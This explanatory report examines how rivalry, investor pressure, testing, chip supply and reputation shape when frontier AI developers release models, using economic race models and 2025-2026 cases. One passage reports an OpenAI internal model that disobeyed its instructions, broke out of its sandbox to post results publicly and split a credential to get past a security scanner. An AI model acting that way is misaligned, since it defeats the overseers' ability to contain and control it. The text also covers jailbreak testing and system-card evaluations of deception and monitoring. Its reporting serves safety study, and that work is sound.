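# How competition and the need for capital affect when AI developers release models

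## How a developer decides when to release a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models and sell access to them through chat applications and through programming interfaces that let other firms put the models in their own products. After a company finishes training a model, it usually spends weeks or months testing it, building protections against misuse and finding the chips to run it before any paying customer can use it. The length of this period is partly a technical matter and partly a choice, and there are two main views of what governs the choice. One is that pressure from rivals and investors leads companies to release models earlier. The other is that the date depends mostly on whether the model is ready, how many chips the company has, and what a bad launch would do to its reputation.

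### The developers and how they pay for their models

The main American developers in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX. All of them need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train models and serve them to customers, and they pay for it in different ways.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. It relied on private investors until 19 November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81 billion and that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion after a day's trading. Before the sale, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute.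 Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to about $67 billion a year. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic can hardly meet them without much higher sales or more outside money.

OpenAI is still private, though it has taken a first step towards a listing. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* put its latest valuation at $852 billion as of June 2026. OpenAI relies more on consumers than Anthropic does. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described its strategy as free access, advertising and very heavy spending on infrastructure, with more than $1.4 trillion in long-term obligations tied to other technology companies.

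Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It has no investors of its own to attract, because Alphabet pays for it from advertising and cloud earnings and from borrowing. SpaceX has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since a merger early in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but Axios pointed out that people who buy its shares are mostly buying a space company with an AI business attached.

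Among the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI has relied on venture capital, and Alibaba funds its Qwen models through its commerce and cloud businesses. Chinese developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They can't undo such a release because they can't recall the downloaded copies.

The companies also have financial ties to one another. The State of AI, an industry website, cites reports that Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic and that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for compute until 2029. If these reports are correct, two of Anthropic's rivals earn money when Claude sells well.

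### What a stock market listing involves

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company must first register the sale with the securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its managers. Under the rules set out in the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), the prospectus must include audited accounts and a description of the risks. SEC staff check the filing for gaps and unclear passages, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* stresses that the company and those who helped prepare the filing remain responsible for its accuracy. Once listed, the company must publish its accounts every quarter.

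A company can also start the process of going public confidentially, by sending the SEC a draft S-1 and revising it in response to comments before competitors and the press can see it. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) mainly requires the company to make the S-1 and its earlier drafts public at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings where it pitches the shares to investors. A confidential filing doesn't commit the company to going public. When Anthropic (2026) announced its own on 1 June, it said only that the filing gave it "the option to go public". The public S-1 followed on 26 October, and trading began 24 days later.

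Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders who wanted an earlier launch could sell their shares but not outvote the founders.

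### From a trained model to a general release

The longest and most expensive stage of building a model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a vast collection. The developer then turns the model into a usable product by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for completing tasks and behaving as intended. This further training is easy to shorten because the developer can stop at almost any point and launch the model, but stopping early leaves the model weaker or less reliable.

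Pre-release testing comes next, although in practice it overlaps with the end of training. The developer checks a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards before others can use it. It publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), false statements, deception of users, and how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. Two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, also contributed evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to improve AI systems.

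A developer can speed up automated tests by running them in parallel and using more chips, but it is harder to speed up the work of skilled people looking for weaknesses. Before launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic ran a public bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of a model's safeguards. UK AISI, however, made progress towards one within what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window", and might well have found more in a longer one. Anthropic launched anyway, reasoning that nobody can prevent every such attack and that the practical aim is to make attacks slow and costly enough to catch.

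No developer can much shorten the work that follows a bad test result. It has to find the cause, change the model or its safeguards, and test again, because results from the old version may not hold for the new one. OpenAI faced this problem twice in August and September 2026. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its September launch because the model had triggered safety protocols. In late September, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

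Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to an older and weaker model. Classifiers that stop dangerous requests but let harmless ones through take longer to build than crude ones. Anthropic openly accepted "overly broad safeguards" so that it could launch safely at the earliest possible date. These blocked most questions on biology and chemistry, including legitimate ones, though the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An earlier release therefore need not mean weaker protection, but in this case it meant that some customers' harmless questions went to the weaker model.

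The developer also needs chips to serve the model. Spending more adds capacity only slowly, because new data centres take a long time to build and other buyers have often reserved the existing ones. In the short run, making existing capacity go further works better. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5, so it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay separately for their use until there was enough capacity to include it again. Customers who paid by volume had full access from the first day.

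Developers can also ration some use through price, which they can set in an afternoon. They charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. Its successor, released in September 2026, kept that base price but cut the price of reusing already processed text by 75%, and it came with new safeguards for business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that such a package could become the new pattern for launches. By November the price had fallen to $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

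Developers rarely release a model to everyone straight after testing. In a restricted release, a developer gives only approved users access to a model or its riskiest abilities. In a general release, any paying customer or member of the public can use it. Anthropic released its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in April 2026. In June it launched one new model under two names: Fable 5 for everybody, with the classifiers on, and Mythos 5 for approved users, with some of them off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a much shorter restricted stage, with access for a limited set of organisations first and for paying users over the following days. Restricted release lets a company earn revenue and claim a lead while it continues the slower work on safeguards. It also makes "the release date" ambiguous,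 because a model may have two or three.

A model may not stay available after its general release. Governments can stop a launch or force a withdrawal, and Anthropic itself suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June launch, then restored it.

### A rule for choosing the week

Suppose the model works, the chips are ready and the company could launch on Monday. Another week of testing pays as long as

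H + Q > R + p × C

H is the expected harm that waiting a week avoids, which is the chance that testers find a serious fault and the company fixes it, times the damage the fault would have done. Q is the monetary value of the gain in quality. R is the revenue the company forgoes by waiting. The chance that a rival launches first during that week is p, and C is the cost of being second, such as losing customers who sign up elsewhere and stay there. Formal models of races between developers are largely about the product pC. The company compares the two sides again each week and launches as soon as the left no longer exceeds the right.

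Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars. The first week of testing avoids 160 of expected harm, and each further week avoids half as much as the one before, because testers find the obvious faults first. Each week also adds 20 in value by improving quality. Waiting costs 50 a week in revenue, there is a 10% chance each week that a rival launches first, and launching second would cost 300. The weekly cost of waiting is therefore 50 + 0.1 × 300 = 80. The first week of testing is worth 180 and the second 100, both more than the cost of waiting. The third is worth only 60, so the company launches after two weeks. The table changes one number at a time.

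| Change from the starting case | Value of testing in weeks 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Cost of waiting a week | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180, 100, 60, 40 | 80 | 2 |
| Harm avoided doubles | 340, 180, 100, 60 | 80 | 3 |
| Quality gain rises from 20 to 50 | 210, 130, 90, 70 | 80 | 3 |
| Revenue forgone rises from 50 to 100 | 180, 100, 60, 40 | 130 | 1 |
| Chance of a rival launching first rises from 10% to 15% | 180, 100, 60, 40 | 95 | 2 |
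| Chance of a rival launching first rises from 10% to 30% | 180, 100, 60, 40 | 140 | 1 |
| Cost of being second rises from 300 to 900 | 180, 100, 60, 40 | 140 | 1 |

When the chance of a rival launching first rises from 10% to 15%, the company is under more pressure but its release date doesn't change, so an unchanged date is weak evidence that rivals do not matter. Once a rival has launched, the company can no longer be first, so p × C drops out, and on the starting numbers it should now test for three weeks instead of two. But its customers may be leaving, which raises R. If revenue forgone rose to 110 a week, the company could justify at most one week of testing. The rule alone does not determine which effect is larger.

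The decision depends heavily on whose harm H includes. If a faulty model helps a criminal break into a hospital, most of the damage falls on people who have no say in the launch. Suppose the company counts only a quarter of the harm, the share it would bear through lawsuits and lost trust. The first week of testing is then worth 60, less than the 80 it costs, so the company launches with no extra testing. Companies may also care about harm to others for its own sake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though he has an interest in being believed.

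The rule covers only the next week of testing, so it works only while each week is worth less than the last. If an outside tester's report is due in week four, the developer has to weigh all four weeks together. The rule also assumes that the chips are ready. If they will not arrive for three weeks, testing during that time doesn't delay the release and costs almost nothing, so a chip shortage can allow safety work that nobody had planned. No developer knows these numbers precisely, and H is the least certain because the faults that matter most are the ones the developer has not found.

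### Release, testing, development and internal use

Discussions of whether AI companies are "rushing" or "slowing down" often conflate a model's release date with the time spent testing it. A model released late may have spent the extra weeks waiting for chips, and a developer may have tested an early one while still training it.

The pace of development, meaning how quickly a company produces more capable models, is separate from when it releases them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability to give work on preventing risks time to catch up. Two months later Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than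 a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay did not affect the release of Fable 5.2, which had already gone on sale on 9 November. It will affect customers only when the next model would otherwise have come out, and further training or testing could still absorb some of the delay or add to it.

Developers also use new models for their own software and research before release, as soon as the models are good enough. Anthropic reports that during pre-release testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and both of OpenAI's system cards have a section on internal deployment. A company that holds a model back from customers gives up sales but can still use the model to build the next one. Some of the risk also begins before release,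 since a model that misbehaves can do damage on the company's own systems during testing.

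## The case that rivalry and investors pull releases forward

Much of the case for this view comes from people who have worked at the companies. They say that even people in the industry who take the dangers seriously feel unable to wait, because they expect a less careful rival to go ahead. Long before frontier AI models existed, economists and philosophers had worked out why this could happen, and their theoretical models make the argument precise enough to test.

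### Warnings from insiders

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. If he is right, worrying about safety can be a reason to hurry, since a company that distrusts its rivals expects more harm from coming second. Samuel Marks, a team leader at Anthropic speaking only for himself, publicly agreed that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

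Coxon told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight (*Scoop*, 2026). This was a forecast, since he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he had worked there for only four months. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes self-interest an unlikely motive, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own abilities. A company can pursue that without releasing anything, so his testimony bears more on the pace of development than on release dates.

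David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models at OpenAI before he quit and explained why in *The Atlantic*. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), his main complaint is that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it had shelved GPT-6.1 that same week. Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture. A company can habitually launch quickly without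 any rival forcing it to, so his account is better evidence that OpenAI hurries than that competition is the reason.

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The appeal makes most sense if careful employees can do little to slow a company that is racing its rivals, because otherwise their departure would make things worse.

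### What 272 experts thought of the danger

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. These experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, each judging only the ones they knew about.

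One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. On a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic), it scored 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts on average gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts may think that racing is easier to fix than risks such as cyberattacks, which stayed at 12%. But a risk that starts high also has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

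When the experts each picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. This may be because racing mostly does harm through other risks. Someone who fears a cyberattack by a carelessly released model would probably choose cyberattacks, even if they blamed the race. Experts did mention race pressure and the advantage of moving first as worsening the most severe risks.

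The study is better evidence that specialists worry about racing than that racing changes release dates. The definition given to the experts already said that competition makes unsafe releases more likely, so they were rating how bad that would be. Specialists who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. The definition also covers states as well as companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety, but that contest differs from one between companies competing for subscribers.

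### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means launching earlier than one otherwise would to keep a rival from launching first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Both would like to wait for the price to fall, but whoever adopts first gains at the other's expense. Each firm sees immediately what the other does, and neither can commit to a date in advance.

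The same reasoning works for a model that gets better with time. Suppose that launching first in week t is worth

100 − (12 − t)²

and launching second is worth 60. The model is fully ready in week 12. Launching one week early costs 1, two weeks early costs 4 and six weeks early costs 36. A firm with no rival waits until week 12 and earns 100.

Two rivals can't both plan to do that. If one expects the other to launch in week 12, it can launch the day before and earn almost 100 instead of 60. The other firm can work this out too, so it plans to launch a day before that. Each step backwards costs a little readiness and avoids the much larger loss from being second, so the planned date keeps moving earlier until leading is worth no more than following:

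100 − (12 − t)² = 60, so 12 − t = √40 ≈ 6.3 and t ≈ 5.7

One firm therefore launches at about week 5.7, the other follows, and both earn 60. Neither would launch earlier, because it would earn more by letting the other go first. If the follower could commit to going second, the leader could wait until week 12 and earn 100, which is 40 more than it earns by launching early, and the follower would lose nothing.

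The chance that a rival launches first was fixed in the rule for choosing the week, but here it depends on the rival's own reasoning. It is close to zero before week 5.7 and close to one afterwards, so two firms that would both prefer to wait can end up waiting less than half as long as they wanted.

The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be second:

| Change from the starting case | Week of the first launch |
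|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
| Following is worth 36 | 4 |
| Following is worth 84 | 8 |
| Following is worth 96 | 10 |
| Following is worth 100 | 12 |
| Following is worth 60, but launching early costs four times as much | 8.8 |

The last row shows a firm that would suffer badly from an unready product, perhaps because its customers are hospitals and banks. It waits longer, but still launches about three weeks earlier than it would without a rival. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date if moving first brings a small enough advantage, so having a rival isn't enough on its own to produce a rush.

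### Why a close race leaves less room for safety

In the pre-emption example, only the firms lose from an early launch, but everyone can lose in the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

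A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. With n teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

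- If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ / (n × e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + e × (n − 1)).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team can go as high as s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the team in second place.

A formula that gives more than 1 means full safety. The last formula comes from the choice facing the team in second place. To overtake a leader with safety s, that team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The team stays behind if (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, which means s is no more than Δ / e. When enmity is complete (e = 1), the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken equals its lead, Δ.

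The table below works out the chance of a disaster for μ = 4 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams raise the danger because it becomes more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. Knowing who is ahead also raises it, mostly when the race is close, because a leader that knows its lead is small cuts safety to match. A team with a comfortable lead was going to be careful anyway, so knowing about the lead adds little safety. If this applies to AI companies, publishing detailed test scores could make them less careful, even though openness usually seems like a safety measure.

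Adding a third team can slightly reduce the danger when enmity between teams is very low, because it raises the chance that the winner is a very capable team, which can take more precautions without losing its lead. The danger also falls when teams differ so much in skill that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Safety at real companies depends on many decisions, and it can suffer even if nobody decides to skip a test. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and suggests that this happens gradually. As development speeds up, reviewers keep their jobs and procedures but have less time to look at each system and less power to stop it. The comparison uses public documents, which rarely record how a company made a particular launch decision, so it is better at describing how this could happen than at showing that it does.

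### When nobody knows what the rival has

A company usually can't see whether its rival has a finished model. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) studied this kind of uncertainty in *Researcher's Dilemma*. In their model, two researchers work on the same problem. Each has a breakthrough at a time the other can't observe, then decides how long to develop the idea before publishing. More time makes the work better, but whoever publishes first gets the credit.

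The numbers from the pre-emption example can show how this works. Suppose an idea that has matured for m weeks is worth V(m) = 100 − (12 − m)² to whoever publishes first, and nothing to the other researcher. The rival might publish at any moment, at a steady rate of h per week, so the chance of still being first after m weeks is exp(−h × m). The researcher chooses m to make V(m) × exp(−h × m) as large as possible. That happens when

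V′(m) / V(m) = h

where V′(m) is how fast the idea is improving. In words, the researcher waits until another week would improve the idea by about the same percentage as the risk of losing it.

| Weekly rate at which the rival publishes | Weeks of maturation | Value of the idea if published first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 5% | 9.6 | 94 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 83 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 54 |

In this model, a researcher facing a 10% weekly risk gives up about a third of the time the idea needs. That choice depends on what the researcher believes about the rival, so an exaggerated fear shortens the work as much as an accurate one, even if the rival has nothing. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, and that it helped to justify pushing ahead.

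Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti found that quality falls when researchers get better at discovering ideas but rises when they get better at developing them. In the example, if both researchers have breakthroughs twice as often, the weekly risk rises from 5% to 10% and the value of the published idea falls from 94 to 83. If ideas also mature twice as fast, the value returns to 94. For AI companies, tools that speed up the training of new models should therefore make launches more rushed, unless tools for testing and fixing models improve at a similar rate.

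The launch of ChatGPT closely resembles this model. OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail and based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude early in 2022 but held it back to do safety research, and then spent about three years catching up.

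This example is striking because Anthropic had not launched anything, and a rumour was enough to bring the release forward. But the account relies on what a few people remember more than three years later. The March plan was also to launch alongside a new model, GPT-4, so the two dates aren't for quite the same product.

### How investors could add to the pressure

None of these models includes investors, but investors can affect how much a company loses by launching second. If they prefer whichever company is ahead, the company that launches second loses some customers and also pays more for capital. It can then afford fewer chips for its next model, which makes it more likely to be second again. In the pre-emption example, if these effects lower the value of following from 60 to 36, the first launch moves from week 5.7 to week 4.

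Investors can also make a delay more expensive, even when no rival is about to launch. They often value a fast-growing company by projecting its recent growth into the future, so a sale shortly before a share offering can be worth more to the company than the same sale a few months later. That would encourage the company to launch a model before the offering.

OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for investors' attention. According to the Inside Retail report, they raced to list first because each saw an early listing as a way to shape how investors would value them both. Executives pressed their advisers for information about the other company's plans, and some banks working for both put up internal barriers to prevent leaks. But a company can speed up a share sale without speeding up its safety testing. Nolan links the listings to model development more directly, writing that as both companies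 prepared to list, they seemed to be struggling to balance safety research against models that would win over developers. That is a reporter's judgement about the companies' priorities, and Nolan doesn't identify a launch that either of them brought forward.

### How AI markets differ from the models

The argument depends on a large reward for launching first, and the size of that reward is unclear. OpenAI's early start with ChatGPT kept it ahead for about three years. But in late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI has since put more resources into its own coding product and into business software. When the lead can change like this, a company that launches second may have a few months of weaker sales rather than lose the whole market. In the pre-emption example, launching second would then be worth about 96, and the first launch would come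 two weeks early instead of six. Those two weeks would still add up for a company that launches several models a year.

Those who worry about racing can reply that the prize is about to grow. If AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, a three-month lead could become one that nobody can close. This is a good reason to expect companies to race to develop models, and it is close to what worried Coxon. But a company could win that race with a model it used only internally, and it might even prefer not to release the model so that rivals couldn't study it. A larger prize from self-improvement therefore strengthens the case that companies are rushing development, but makes that case less relevant to when customers get access.

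The argument also depends on safety work delaying releases. It often does, but a company can also accept other drawbacks, as Anthropic did with its overly broad safeguards for Fable 5. Restricted releases, like that of Mythos Preview, should also reduce some of the pressure on the general release date.

*Racing to the precipice* models a race in which one mistake is the end for everyone. Most faults in released AI models so far have been fixable, and the company responsible can lose customers, be sued or face government intervention. These consequences give companies a reason to be careful that the paper's teams lack. But because most faults can be fixed, companies are also tempted to release first and repair later. Robinson objects to this approach, which works well only until a fault appears that nobody can repair.

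AI companies are also not complete enemies. Google reportedly owns a stake in Anthropic, so it gets back some of what it loses when a customer moves from Gemini to Claude. In the model, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the level of safety that a leader can maintain with the same lead. The pre-emption example also lets a firm launch at any moment, but real firms need enough chips first. If everyone knows that a rival won't have enough chips until March, nobody needs to launch in January to stay ahead of it.

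### Predictions

If rivalry and investors lead developers to release models earlier, several things should be true that would be surprising if only readiness, capacity and reputation determined release dates.

- Companies should bring launches forward when they learn that a rival is about to launch, and they should do it before the rival launches. Two launches in the same week prove little, because the companies may have finished at the same time. The best evidence would be a planned date that changed after news about the rival.
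- A company with a long lead should spend longer on testing than one with a rival close behind. If companies hurry just as much when they are far ahead, a habit of fast launches would be a better explanation than pre-emption.
- When competition moves a date, some of the time should come out of testing, and users should find more serious faults after launch. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, saw players take more risks when they fell behind in a laboratory game, but a company could instead save time by training for less long or by serving fewer customers at first.
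- Companies that depend on outside capital should launch sooner before a funding round or a listing than they otherwise would. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison, since it faces the same rivals but doesn't have to raise its own money.
- A delay that affects only one company should cost it customers who do not come back, while a delay that affects every company should cost each of them much less. If customers wait for the delayed model, or return once it is available, then being second isn't very costly and there is little reason to rush.

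## The case that readiness, capacity and reputation set the date

Developers who aren't afraid of coming second may still launch often simply because they can build models faster than they used to. On this view, they don't launch even sooner because their model is unfinished, they are short of chips, or they fear that a bad launch would hurt them more than a late one. Rivals still matter because they raise the standard a new model has to meet, but their launches don't make another developer's model ready any sooner.

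### What developers learn from releasing a model

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models gradually is safer than holding them back, though in 2019 it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. At the time, according to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so it treated weak systems with great caution as practice for that moment. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, its faults are a good guide to the faults of the next one, and the developer learns most about those faults by putting the model into use. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

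The argument depends on progress being gradual and on early faults being small enough to repair. It also affects whether developers must show that a model is safe or others must show that it is dangerous. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company was moving towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hardest to produce for new kinds of danger, because nobody has yet built tests for them.

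The best evidence for OpenAI's position comes from a model that only its own staff could use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which were to post results on the project's website. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from posting anything outside, and then posted the results. In another task, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces once they were past the scanner.

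OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

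So use does reveal faults that tests miss. But OpenAI learned all this from closely monitored use inside the company, so the case supports a restricted release better than an early general one. A general release would teach a developer more about misuse, since its staff don't use a model as criminals would, but criminals would be learning at the same time. Nobody was hurt in this case, but a developer can't always take back what a model has done. Although OpenAI quickly closed the public post, other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

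Iterative deployment doesn't determine which week a company launches in. A company that wanted to beat a rival could give the same reasons for releasing a model early as one that wanted to learn from its use. What a company does after the launch is better evidence of its motive, because one that releases models to learn from them should widen access in steps and stop when it finds something wrong.

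### Waiting for chips

Shortages of compute have delayed several launches. On 1 April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned customers to expect late releases, slow service and broken features, and appealed for chips in batches of 100,000, according to *OpenAI’s new releases delayed due to capacity challenges* (2025). Three days later he postponed GPT-5 by a few months. His reasons, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'*, were that OpenAI could make the model much better than it had first thought, that combining its parts was harder than expected, and that it wanted enough capacity for "unprecedented demand". The public appeal for chips makes the shortage easy to believe, although a chief executive explaining a delay would naturally mention how good and popular the product will be.

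OpenAI was under pressure at the time. In January the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, which reached the top of the app stores and shook investors' confidence in American companies. Altman responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to Fortune (2025), yet about two months later he postponed the most important one. In the same announcement he said that OpenAI would release two other models, o3 and o4-mini, "after all". A company can therefore delay its main model and still launch often, so a count of launches alone would not show the delay.

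Developers run short of computing capacity partly because they have to buy chips before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too many, which could bankrupt Anthropic if demand fell short. He has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk. By April 2026, renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, 48% more than two months earlier, according to the investor Tunguz. Tunguz also quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute".

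Google was also late, despite having some of the largest data centres in the world. In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the most powerful model Google was then working on, was months behind schedule. The delay came when Google had more reason than most companies to hurry, because its cash flow had just turned negative and investors and competitors were questioning its standing.

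People disagree about what caused the delay. MarketScale, a business news site, linked it to a compute shortage that also led Google to cap Meta's use of Gemini. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that low morale was part of the problem. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis blamed Google's wider decline on departing researchers and on how it divided its chips between Gemini and its cloud business. Their diagnosis deserves some caution, because they also put Google's chance of returning to the frontier at zero about two months before it launched Gemini 4.

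When chips are the bottleneck, pressure from a rival may not change the release date. Suppose a company will finish testing in week 8 and have enough chips in week 10. If a rival's pressure leads it to finish testing in week 6, it still launches in week 10. If the chips arrive in week 7 instead, the same cut moves the launch from week 8 to week 7. Rivals should therefore have the most influence on release dates at companies with spare capacity.

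A company's shortage of chips is also partly its own choice, because it decides how to divide them among research, training and customers. It can also limit use instead of delaying the launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Companies compete on capacity too. When Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

### AI that helps build AI

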